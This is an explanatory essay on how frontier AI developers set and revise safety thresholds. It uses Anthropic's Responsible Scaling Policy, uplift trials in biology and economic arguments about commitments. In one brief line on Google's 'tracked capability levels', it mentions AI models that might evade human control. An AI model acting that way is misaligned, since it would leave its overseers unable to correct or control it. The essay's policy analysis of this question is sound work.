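# Revising the risk thresholds used in safety evaluations of frontier AI models

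## What a safety threshold is and which parts of it can change

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Many companies that build such models publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that states in advance which dangerous abilities would call for which protections. A threshold is the point at which stronger protections become necessary. Typical thresholds concern help with biological weapons, attacks on computer systems and the automation of AI research. Evaluators inside or outside the company test new models against these thresholds.

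Companies also rewrite their thresholds as models and protections improve and people learn more about the risks. A rule from 2023 can be too strict or too lax by 2026. A rewritten threshold may allow the same level of risk as before, or it may allow a model that the earlier version would have stopped. Readers often can't tell which from the published sentence, because it leaves out parts of the threshold.

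### One rule, taken apart

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the framework of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, is the ninth version since September 2023. One of its thresholds covers existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use such weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic plans to maintain a set of protections that it calls ASL-3. They include classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls.

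That rule has six linked parts. The first is the accepted risk, meaning how likely and how severe a harm the developer will tolerate. Anthropic gives no number for it. The closest it comes is recommending that every developer in the industry argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. The second part is the threat scenario, which describes who does the harm and how. Here it involves a person or small group with modest training, a known type of weapon, and access through the product or through theft. The third part, the capability description, follows from the scenario. Most people mean this part when they speak of "the threshold", and in this rule it is the wording about significant help.

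A threshold's wording has no effect until somebody tests a model against it. An indicator is a test whose result evaluators take as evidence that a model has or has not reached the threshold. One indicator for biological weapons is the uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using uplift trials with novices, tests of automated work on acquiring pathogens, and a public biology benchmark. The cut score is the result at which evaluators treat the threshold as reached. The last two parts are the required safeguard and the decision that depends on it, such as whether to release the model.

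Anthropic's rule on known weapons has neither an indicator nor a cut score. In the policy, the company explains that it currently cannot specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for strong arguments instead, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Anthropic publishes the test results afterwards, in Risk Reports issued every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate.

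The same policy defines its threshold for automated AI research in more detail. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. The policy defines a dramatic acceleration as an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress, compared with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work.

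A numerical estimate may not settle whether a threshold has been met. METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The best estimate is just under the threshold, and the interval extends to both sides of it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, according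 to its statement quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic's policy permits this because it contains the word "expect". A company that counted only observations could have waited to declare the threshold met, even with the same estimate.

### Four kinds of threshold

Rule-makers can draw the line at different places along the chain, and the kinds of threshold differ mainly in where they draw it.

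A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a well-known American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A risk threshold can also be qualitative, and Anthropic's phrase about people not becoming significantly more likely to cause catastrophe is close to one. Risk thresholds are attractive because they concern the harm itself, in units that apply to cyberattacks and pathogens alike, but the risk from AI is hard to estimate. Airlines have long records of failures to count. *Thresholds for Frontier AI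 Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) points out that frontier AI has little history to draw on, may fail in unprecedented ways, and acts within a society whose responses are hard to model.

To set outcome-based thresholds, a developer lists outcomes it regards as intolerable, then threat scenarios that could produce them. One outcome in Meta's framework, as METR reproduced it in December 2025, is the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. One scenario under that outcome is a small cell whose members can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. A model reaches Meta's "critical" level if it would uniquely enable someone to execute such a scenario; the "high" and "moderate" levels depend on how much help it gives towards one. The Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, likes this approach because scenarios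 stay relevant longer than lists of skills, and because much of biology is useful to both doctors and attackers. The approach is poor at measuring how test results relate to outcomes. Someone has to judge whether the model, and nothing else available, made the scenario possible, which can't be determined from a benchmark score.

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that a model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access but no human directing each step, it can find unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. OpenAI judged that Astra is its first model to meet this threshold. Evaluators can test for such an ability far more easily than they can estimate the yearly probability of a disaster. But the ability is only a stand-in for risk,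 which also depends on factors that a capability test doesn't cover: how many attackers there are, whether they can access the model, and how well defended their targets are.

Compute thresholds are a less direct measure of risk, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its provider. Anyone with the training records can check the figure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts. But compute is a crude measure of danger. A FLOP threshold can miss a small model with a dangerous skill and include large harmless ones, and it becomes outdated as developers learn to do more with less computation. Koessler and colleagues and the Forum both consider it suitable only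 as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Most developers have chosen capability thresholds. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of which had capability thresholds. Sixteen companies had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had yet to publish one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories of the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. The text of Anthropic's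 rule on known weapons would not by itself meet the requirement that tiers be measurable, though Anthropic notes that it handles legal requirements beyond its policy in separate documents.

### From accepted risk to a capability

If risk is what matters but capabilities are easier to test, a developer has reason to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues propose. The developer, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is too much. The developer then builds risk models, which trace the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and uses them to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer also works out which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit, and from then on bases its decisions mainly on the capability threshold.

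The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer accepts an added chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per year that someone uses its model in a mass-casualty attack. Its risk model assumes ten people a year who have basic training and attempt such an attack, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. If the model raises that chance to *p*, then

added risk per year = 10 × (*p* − 0.000001)

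(Adding up the ten chances is accurate enough when they are this small.) The added risk reaches 0.0001 when *p* is 0.000011, so the capability threshold should be set where a model makes a novice about eleven times as likely to succeed. Evaluators next need a test on which a model of that strength gets a recognisable score. They can then use the test to check each new model without repeating the calculation.

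The permitted increase depends heavily on the number of attempts a year, which nobody knows. It is elevenfold with ten attempts but only twofold with a hundred. Koessler and colleagues accept this weakness and call AI risk estimates highly unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds without dictating it. They would also let risk estimates directly inform a particular release decision, as one consideration among several, and would give the estimates more weight if they improve.

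They still see reasons to set a limit on risk, even with inputs like these. One is consistency, since a developer that sets its thresholds for cyberattacks and for biology separately, by feel, may accept far more danger in one field than in the other without noticing. They also observe that companies tended to ask whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Their most practical argument is that a company should fix the limit before its model is finished, because afterward it has every incentive to find the risk acceptable. They acknowledge that a company that cannot move the limit may produce an artificially low risk estimate instead. Someone also still has to weigh harms against benefits and decide what to do about uncertainty, which is why they think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limit.

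The Forum divides the roles in much the same way and calls capability thresholds an effective compromise. Its members were already using them, so its endorsement adds little support, but the argument from unreliable estimates doesn't depend on that endorsement.

### Risk before and after safeguards

In the invented example, *p* was the novice's chance of success with a model that answers every question. Most capability thresholds also refer to a model without protections. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines its thresholds as capability levels at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". A developer has to judge separately the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once protections are in place.

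Without safeguards, a model that raises the novice's chance to 0.000051 adds 0.0005 to the yearly risk, five times the accepted amount. Suppose filters block nine in ten of the people who seek its help, and those people fall back on their unaided chance. The added risk then drops to 0.00005, half of what the developer accepts, so on these numbers the developer may release the model. The model is still over the capability threshold, because it increases the novice's chance fifty-one-fold and the threshold is an elevenfold increase. Better filters can therefore change what the developer may do with a model above the threshold without changing the threshold itself.

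The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) names the two judgements separately. An "enabling capability threshold" marks abilities that could lead to extreme harm without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" marks whether the developer can go ahead once safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover both whether its models have crossed the thresholds and how much risk remains after its protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review at each stage, from research to internal use to public release, in which the company asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. According to the Forum, Meta's levels belong to the second judgement because Meta assigns them for a proposed form of release. The same model could therefore rank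 lower if it were offered through a closed service than if anyone could download its weights.

Readers who miss this difference can read too much or too little risk into a company's announcement. A company that reports a model over a threshold has not necessarily accepted more risk. A company that cites better filters as its reason for raising a capability threshold is treating a change in residual risk as a reason to change a limit on capability.

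OpenAI's leaders have suggested common limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in Greek. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare perplexity values, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A reader would have to follow both the measure and the state of the safeguards to know what the limit allowed.

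### Changing one link at a time

A developer can change any one of the six links without changing the other five. The table continues the invented example with a model that has just been through an uplift trial. Graders scored attack plans out of 100, and novices who used the model scored 24 points higher than novices who had only a web search. The cut score is a 20-point lead, so the model is over the threshold.

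| Link | Rule as it stands | Change to this link alone | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 1,000 per year | Nothing, until someone recalculates the links below |
| Threat scenario | Novice with a chat product | Team of trained biologists | Its status is open; the trial tested the wrong people |
| Capability description | "Significant help" | "Decisive help" | It may fall below the line |
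| Indicator | Novices write a plan | Novices do the laboratory work | Its lead shrinks to 8 points and it falls below the line |
| Cut score | Lead of 20 points | Lead of 30 points | It falls below the line |
| Safeguard and decision | General release with filters | Release to vetted laboratories only | It stays above the line; fewer people can use it |

Outsiders can see a change from "significant" to "decisive" by comparing two versions of the framework. But if the developer's published rule doesn't specify a test, as with Anthropic's rule on known weapons, a new indicator or cut score won't change its wording. A model that needed filters last month can stop needing them while the published rule stays the same. Changes in testing can also cause more models to cross the threshold. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. If they give the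 model better tools and several attempts at each answer, the lead might rise from 24 points to 35, and models that used to fall below the threshold would now cross it.

Changing the test can be reasonable, since laboratory work may well be better evidence of danger than a written plan. But the 20-point cut score was set for the old test. If a model that makes novices eleven times as likely to succeed gets a lead of only 7 points in the laboratory, then the equivalent cut score is 7, and the model with a lead of 8 is still over the threshold. A developer that changes the test but keeps the 20-point cut score has loosened its rule, perhaps without meaning to.

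Anthropic has changed an indicator in this way and reported it. The October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes reviews the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). The original policy had specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. In its latest round of tests, the company had used different tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. It believed the new tasks gave a stronger assessment of the same benchmark, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. That may be right, but an outsider would need results for one model on both sets of tasks to check it, and the entry doesn't provide them. Anthropic also admitted that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, but it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the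 model's capabilities was low.

An indicator can become less useful over time. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The capability description had not changed, but the decision depended more on the judgement of the people applying it.

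## Arguments for revising thresholds

The case for letting developers and regulators revise thresholds rests on four premises, which don't all support the same kind of change. First, the early thresholds predate any model with the abilities they describe. Second, a model's abilities don't reliably predict the harm that will follow. Third, a threshold that is too low has drawbacks. Fourth, if crossing a threshold triggers a duty that the developer can't afford, the developer has a reason not to declare it crossed.

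### Thresholds written before the capabilities existed

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions. Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy that month and said it had found capability levels set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

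Its main example is biology. Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that evaluators can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results don't make a strong case that the risk is high either. Longer studies might, but more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, recounts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

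Google DeepMind has a similar difficulty with safeguards. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) put off work on risks that would need capabilities not yet on the horizon, partly because safeguards are "much easier to design when it is known how capabilities will arise". Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google may likewise wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose protections, because it cannot always anticipate which ones will suit models beyond the current frontier. Anthropic had trouble with the capability description and its tests, so its experience supports changing those parts of the rule, while Google's supports changing the safeguard.

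Not having seen a capability is a weak excuse, though, because frameworks exist to prepare for unseen capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with older dangerous industries, which improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, and a dangerous ability may arrive before adequate safeguards do. Developers can also simply treat an ambiguous threshold as crossed instead of rewriting it, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

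Shah and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma. Early precautions rest on little evidence and are therefore more likely to be counterproductive, but waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option when the harm could be severe. They propose preparing now for risks from capabilities they can foresee and deferring the rest until there is more evidence. They assume that abilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually. They also think progress may accelerate, which would leave less time to write a rule after seeing a capability coming. Their argument is a good reason to revise a threshold while models are still well short of it, but a much weaker one once a model's test results are in.

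Treating an ambiguous threshold as crossed works only while the developer can afford the safeguards. Anthropic says it could put the ASL-3 protections in place at reasonable cost, but doubts this will be true of higher levels.

### Capability and risk can come apart

Capability is only a proxy for risk, and the relation between the two changes over time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does not define frontier AI by a fixed amount of training computation, and notes that what counts as frontier AI changes with the tools, permissions and operating environments that models have.

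The clearest measurements come from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to work out which materials they needed. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

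Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The models may have helped with some individual steps. Of the people with them, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with language models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

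The leading models of 2025 did far better on written tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite an earlier result in which the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. That model would have far exceeded a cut score set at the level of an average expert on that test, even though novices in a laboratory were gaining little from such models at the time. Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

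The trial does not show that the models were safe. So few people finished the core tasks that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now old. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended, which supports Anthropic's complaint about slow studies.

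Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on biology tasks that people do at a computer. They tested ten people without a scientific background on written questions, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience on longer coding tasks. With language models, these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. The lower bound of this interval is just above the upper bound in the laboratory trial, although the models were of the same generation. The studies don't contradict each other, because this one measured correct answers and the laboratory trial measured completed laboratory work. But a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same models depending on which kind of test its rule used.

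In the computer study, the models on their own often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. As people become better at using models, the danger from an unchanged model can rise, and a threshold based on the novices of 2025 would then be too high. Hong and colleagues also expect novices to learn to get more help from models.

In cybersecurity, how much harm a capable model can do also depends on the defenders. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, which would normally be a reason for very strong protection against theft. But it recommends only a moderate level of security at its cyber threshold. It reasons that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft, and that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. Shah and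 colleagues describe how defenders could use AI to patch holes in critical infrastructure quickly, so that attackers achieve less even with a capable model.

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers using an AI model need ten days to turn a newly announced software flaw into a working attack, and hospitals take 30 days to install the fix. The hospitals are exposed for 20 days. If they learn to install fixes in 12 days, they are exposed for only two, even though the model is just as capable. If a later model then cuts the attackers' preparation to three days, the exposure rises to nine.

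Google gives no measurement of how fast defenders adapt. If it overestimates their speed, other people's systems will be harmed. This is a serious objection to relaxing security based on a forecast, but a developer could address it by waiting for measured patching times and tightening its rule again if patching slowed. The objection would also apply to a developer that kept its old rule without checking patching times while attackers got faster.

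### The costs of setting a threshold too low

Shah and colleagues warn that premature safeguards and regulations often reduce benefits without a matching reduction in harm. Their example is airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits with no adverse effect on safety. The example is a poor parallel because the American reform deregulated fares and routes but left the safety rules in force.

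Karnofsky's account of working under Anthropic's old policy is more relevant, though it gives one insider's impressions and no data on costs. To meet its ASL-3 security standard, the company worked mostly on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He considers those limits a pretty good bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. He is also unsure whether the company should have put so much energy into making the filters on a few weapons topics very hard to get around, when it might have covered more topics somewhat less reliably. The filters also blocked harmless requests, and staff had to deal with the customers who complained or wanted exemptions.

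He also warns that people who find a safeguard unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. He expects that if a company slowed down because of evidence that others found unconvincing, they would mostly see the slowdown as "crying wolf".

A defender of low thresholds can answer that the costs are lopsided, since a late product is a trivial loss next to an epidemic. Let *C* be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the loss if a dangerous model goes without them. If the safeguards prevent the loss completely, they are worth having when the chance *q* that the model is dangerous satisfies

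*q* × *L* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*L*

With invented values of 1 for the cost of safeguards (*C*) and 1,000 for the loss they would prevent (*L*), the developer should act when the chance of that loss exceeds 1 in 1,000. So the defender is right that the threshold should be low. But 999 out of 1,000 models at that threshold will be harmless, so staff, customers and officials will see repeated false alarms. If they stop taking the alarms seriously and apply the safeguards so carelessly that these prevent only half the loss for the same cost, the chance needed to justify the safeguards doubles to 1 in 500.

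A developer can also keep the low threshold and make the first response less demanding. In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" below its main thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction and for models that might evade human control. A model that reaches one gets a risk assessment and protections in proportion to the danger. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe, only at the higher level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the new levels an improvement but says that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. Burdens like those Karnofsky describes are therefore a reason to raise a threshold only if the developer has no less demanding response at the lower one.

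### Duties that a developer cannot afford

Karnofsky's main argument is about incentives. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of policies like Anthropic's, and he joined the company full-time in January 2025. He writes that people generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers once it reached the next thresholds for weapons and AI research. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the use of models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that describes the highest standard of protection for model weights as "currently not possible".

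Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky also expected it to do the public little good, because the evidence would be too ambiguous to persuade governments, and some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

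The pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up in AI progress was so close to Anthropic's threshold that somebody had to judge whether the threshold had been crossed. Under the old policy, that person could have been deciding whether their own employer had to stop work.

This is a good argument for changing the duty to pause, but a weak one for changing the threshold. If Anthropic had kept the duty and raised the capability threshold, the pressure would have eased for a while and then returned as its models approached the new line. If it had instead kept the threshold and replaced the pause with a less demanding requirement, staff could have reported a crossing without triggering a pause, and outsiders would have learned that a model had reached that level. The threshold itself needs to change only if it has another flaw, such as vague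 wording or a changed link to risk.

Anthropic's later actions fit this reading. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the new policy dropped the commitment to pause. At the threshold for automated AI research, the company now commits to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. In November 2026 it announced that it had met that threshold. One announcement proves little, since its models had also improved and nobody knows what it would have declared under the old rule. Williams and Freund also point out that version 3.0 replaced two thresholds for AI research with one. Karnofsky's argument about incentives does not explain that change.

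A lighter duty also has a drawback. Anthropic based its old safeguards on what it thought would keep risk low, and Karnofsky acknowledges that the new approach no longer derives its goals that way. In the earlier invented example, if the filters stopped only five in ten would-be attackers instead of nine, the added risk would rise from half the accepted amount to two and a half times that amount. Such a change is threshold drift if it raises the accepted level of risk without an open decision to accept more. It is not a recalibration, which responds to new evidence while keeping the accepted risk constant. Anthropic says that it could have defined its higher safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

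Critics can also say that the duty was supposed to be burdensome. Karnofsky himself credits the old policy with making Anthropic build better defences against misuse than it would otherwise have had, because staff in many departments knew that the company had publicly committed itself. He answers that pressure works when the target is ambitious but achievable, as it was for those defences, but distorts people's judgement when the target isn't achievable. That doesn't help anyone who had relied on the commitment. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it.

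The old duty was also less rigid than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that using the clause would have created a new perverse incentive to argue that Anthropic's model added little to the risk from other companies' models, even when it added a lot.

A more promising alternative is to leave both the threshold and the duty alone and have an independent evaluator, who has no product to delay, judge whether the threshold has been crossed. Karnofsky wants external review of Anthropic's risk assessments, but he calls it both high-stakes and experimental, and version 3.0 requires it only under narrow conditions. Until that changes, Williams and Freund write, the company will in effect be "grading its own homework". External review could make the finding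 more honest. But if the reviewer found that a duty the developer couldn't meet had come into force, the developer would still have to decide what to do, so the duty might need to change anyway.

### A power to revise in both directions

Hong and colleagues conclude that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models". The four premises support this conclusion insofar as somebody needs the power to change a threshold after publishing it, but they don't show that thresholds should generally go up. A vague threshold may be too high or too low. Faster patching could justify a higher cyber threshold, while more skilful use of models by novices could justify a lower biological one. False alarms favour higher thresholds, but a less burdensome first response would weaken that argument. Karnofsky's argument is mostly about the duty.

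None of this establishes that any particular revision is right. For example, a developer that wants to raise its biological threshold because models give novices little help in the laboratory would need to show that this is still true of its current models, and a trial that used models from mid-2025 can't show that.

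## Arguments for keeping thresholds fixed

Many people who object to revising thresholds agree that the early ones had flaws. They worry that developers revise their own thresholds, often when a model is close to crossing one. They argue that a threshold is useful because it constrains the developer, that outsiders can't check the reasons for a revision, that other people rely on the published threshold, and that wrongly raising a threshold does more damage than keeping one that is too low.

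### Promises that become expensive to keep

Economists studied promises of this kind before AI companies made any. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that makes the best choice at every moment can end up worse off than one that follows a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better overall if nobody built houses. The government wants people to believe it will never build levees there. But once houses are there, the levees are worth their cost and the government builds them, so people who foresee this build the houses.

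Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan in advance but no longer the best choice when the time comes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that the problem arises even if the government wants exactly what its citizens want and nothing unforeseen happens. An AI developer also has a commercial interest in breaking its promise, so its temptation is stronger than such a government's.

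Before a dangerous model exists, a developer gains by promising to pause if the right safeguards aren't in place. The promise reassures governments, attracts careful staff and gives engineers a reason to build the safeguards early. By the time the model is ready, the developer has had most of these benefits, and pausing would mostly be a loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer would lose 10 by pausing, through lost sales and lost ground to rivals. It would lose 12 by openly breaking its policy, because customers and officials would stop trusting it, but only 3 by rewriting the policy first. The developer would therefore rewrite the policy, and the high loss from an open breach would not make it pause. If it would lose 11 by rewriting, it would pause, so the promise holds only while the loss from rewriting is more than 10. The promise also weakens as the model becomes more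 profitable. If a more valuable model raised the loss from pausing to 15, the developer would break the policy openly even if it could not rewrite it.

Engineers who expect their company to revise its risk thresholds have less reason to spend years on a difficult safeguard. The safeguard is then missing when a model that needs it arrives, and revising the thresholds looks like the sensible choice.

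Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone notices a breach, and suggested making the rules slow to change. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to their research and says the reforms arguably helped keep inflation low. But a central bank usually can't repeal the law that binds it, whereas an AI company can replace its voluntary policy.

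Karnofsky disputes that rewriting is easy. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of what he calls "a very long and effortful process". He also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a public goal can motivate a company without the threat of a pause, because staff and leaders would be embarrassed to miss the goal.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a non-binding goal to build an internal method that would match or beat all the outside participants in the company's reward programme at getting past its weapons filters. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reports that it finished on 6 October 2026. However, Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and judged the result itself.

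A delayed training run is better evidence, because the company gave up time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. So a company can hold back without a binding threshold. In the invented example, though, a six-week delay might cost 2, less than the cost of rewriting. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if its safeguards needed another two years.

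In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". According to Mathur, Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block a model's release, or even its training. A developer could not escape such a law by editing its own policy.

### Outsiders can't see the reasons

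A developer usually gains from raising a threshold. It also holds the test results, sales forecasts and early versions of the next model. MalcolmMcLeod, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was astonished that others could discuss the 2026 changes at length without mentioning the personal fortunes Amodei and Karnofsky stood to gain from Anthropic's stock-market listing.

A developer's financial interest makes its explanation for a revision less informative, though the revision may still be right. Suppose ten developers each raise a threshold and say new evidence shows the old one was too strict. Three are right and have recalibrated, while the other seven have thin evidence and their thresholds have drifted. An outsider who sees only the explanations should give each developer a 30% chance of being right. This also hurts the three honest developers, because the outsider can't identify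 them.

The same suspicion doesn't apply when a developer lowers its threshold, because the stricter rule burdens the developer itself. This argument is therefore a reason to distrust changes that loosen a rule, but not to freeze a rule that needs tightening.

People who can't see the evidence for a revision have to rely on a presumption, and a presumption against loosening thresholds is sensible when the developer profits from loosening them. Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, and to resist when a company replaces a good policy for a poor reason but not every time it changes a policy. That is reasonable for people who can see the evidence. The developer can weaken the presumption by showing its evidence to an independent evaluator.

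The timing of the change also matters. A company that raises a threshold years before any model comes near it can't know which product it is helping. Anthropic says it restructured its policy before reaching the higher levels, and Karnofsky thinks a change at the last moment would have sent a much worse signal. But Anthropic's leaders already thought they might well cross those thresholds within two years, so they had a fair idea of who would benefit.

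Fixed thresholds also make gradual change easier to notice. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow by "frog-boiling", with no single moment when people become alarmed. This resembles what sociologists call normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept each small departure from a rule as normal.

### People who relied on the published line

A developer's published threshold affects decisions outside the company. A government may delay a law because developers have promised to restrain themselves, a researcher may take a job because of the developer's policy, and a rival may copy that policy. If the developer then changes the threshold, the government, researcher and rival will have relied on a commitment that no longer holds.

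When Anthropic replaced its first Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a research organisation, objected that the new version described thresholds and safeguards more vaguely. He wrote that diluting a robust measure after committing to it "is not how genuine commitments are upheld". Other readers replied that the original was less exact than it looked, because it presented its test tasks only as placeholders.

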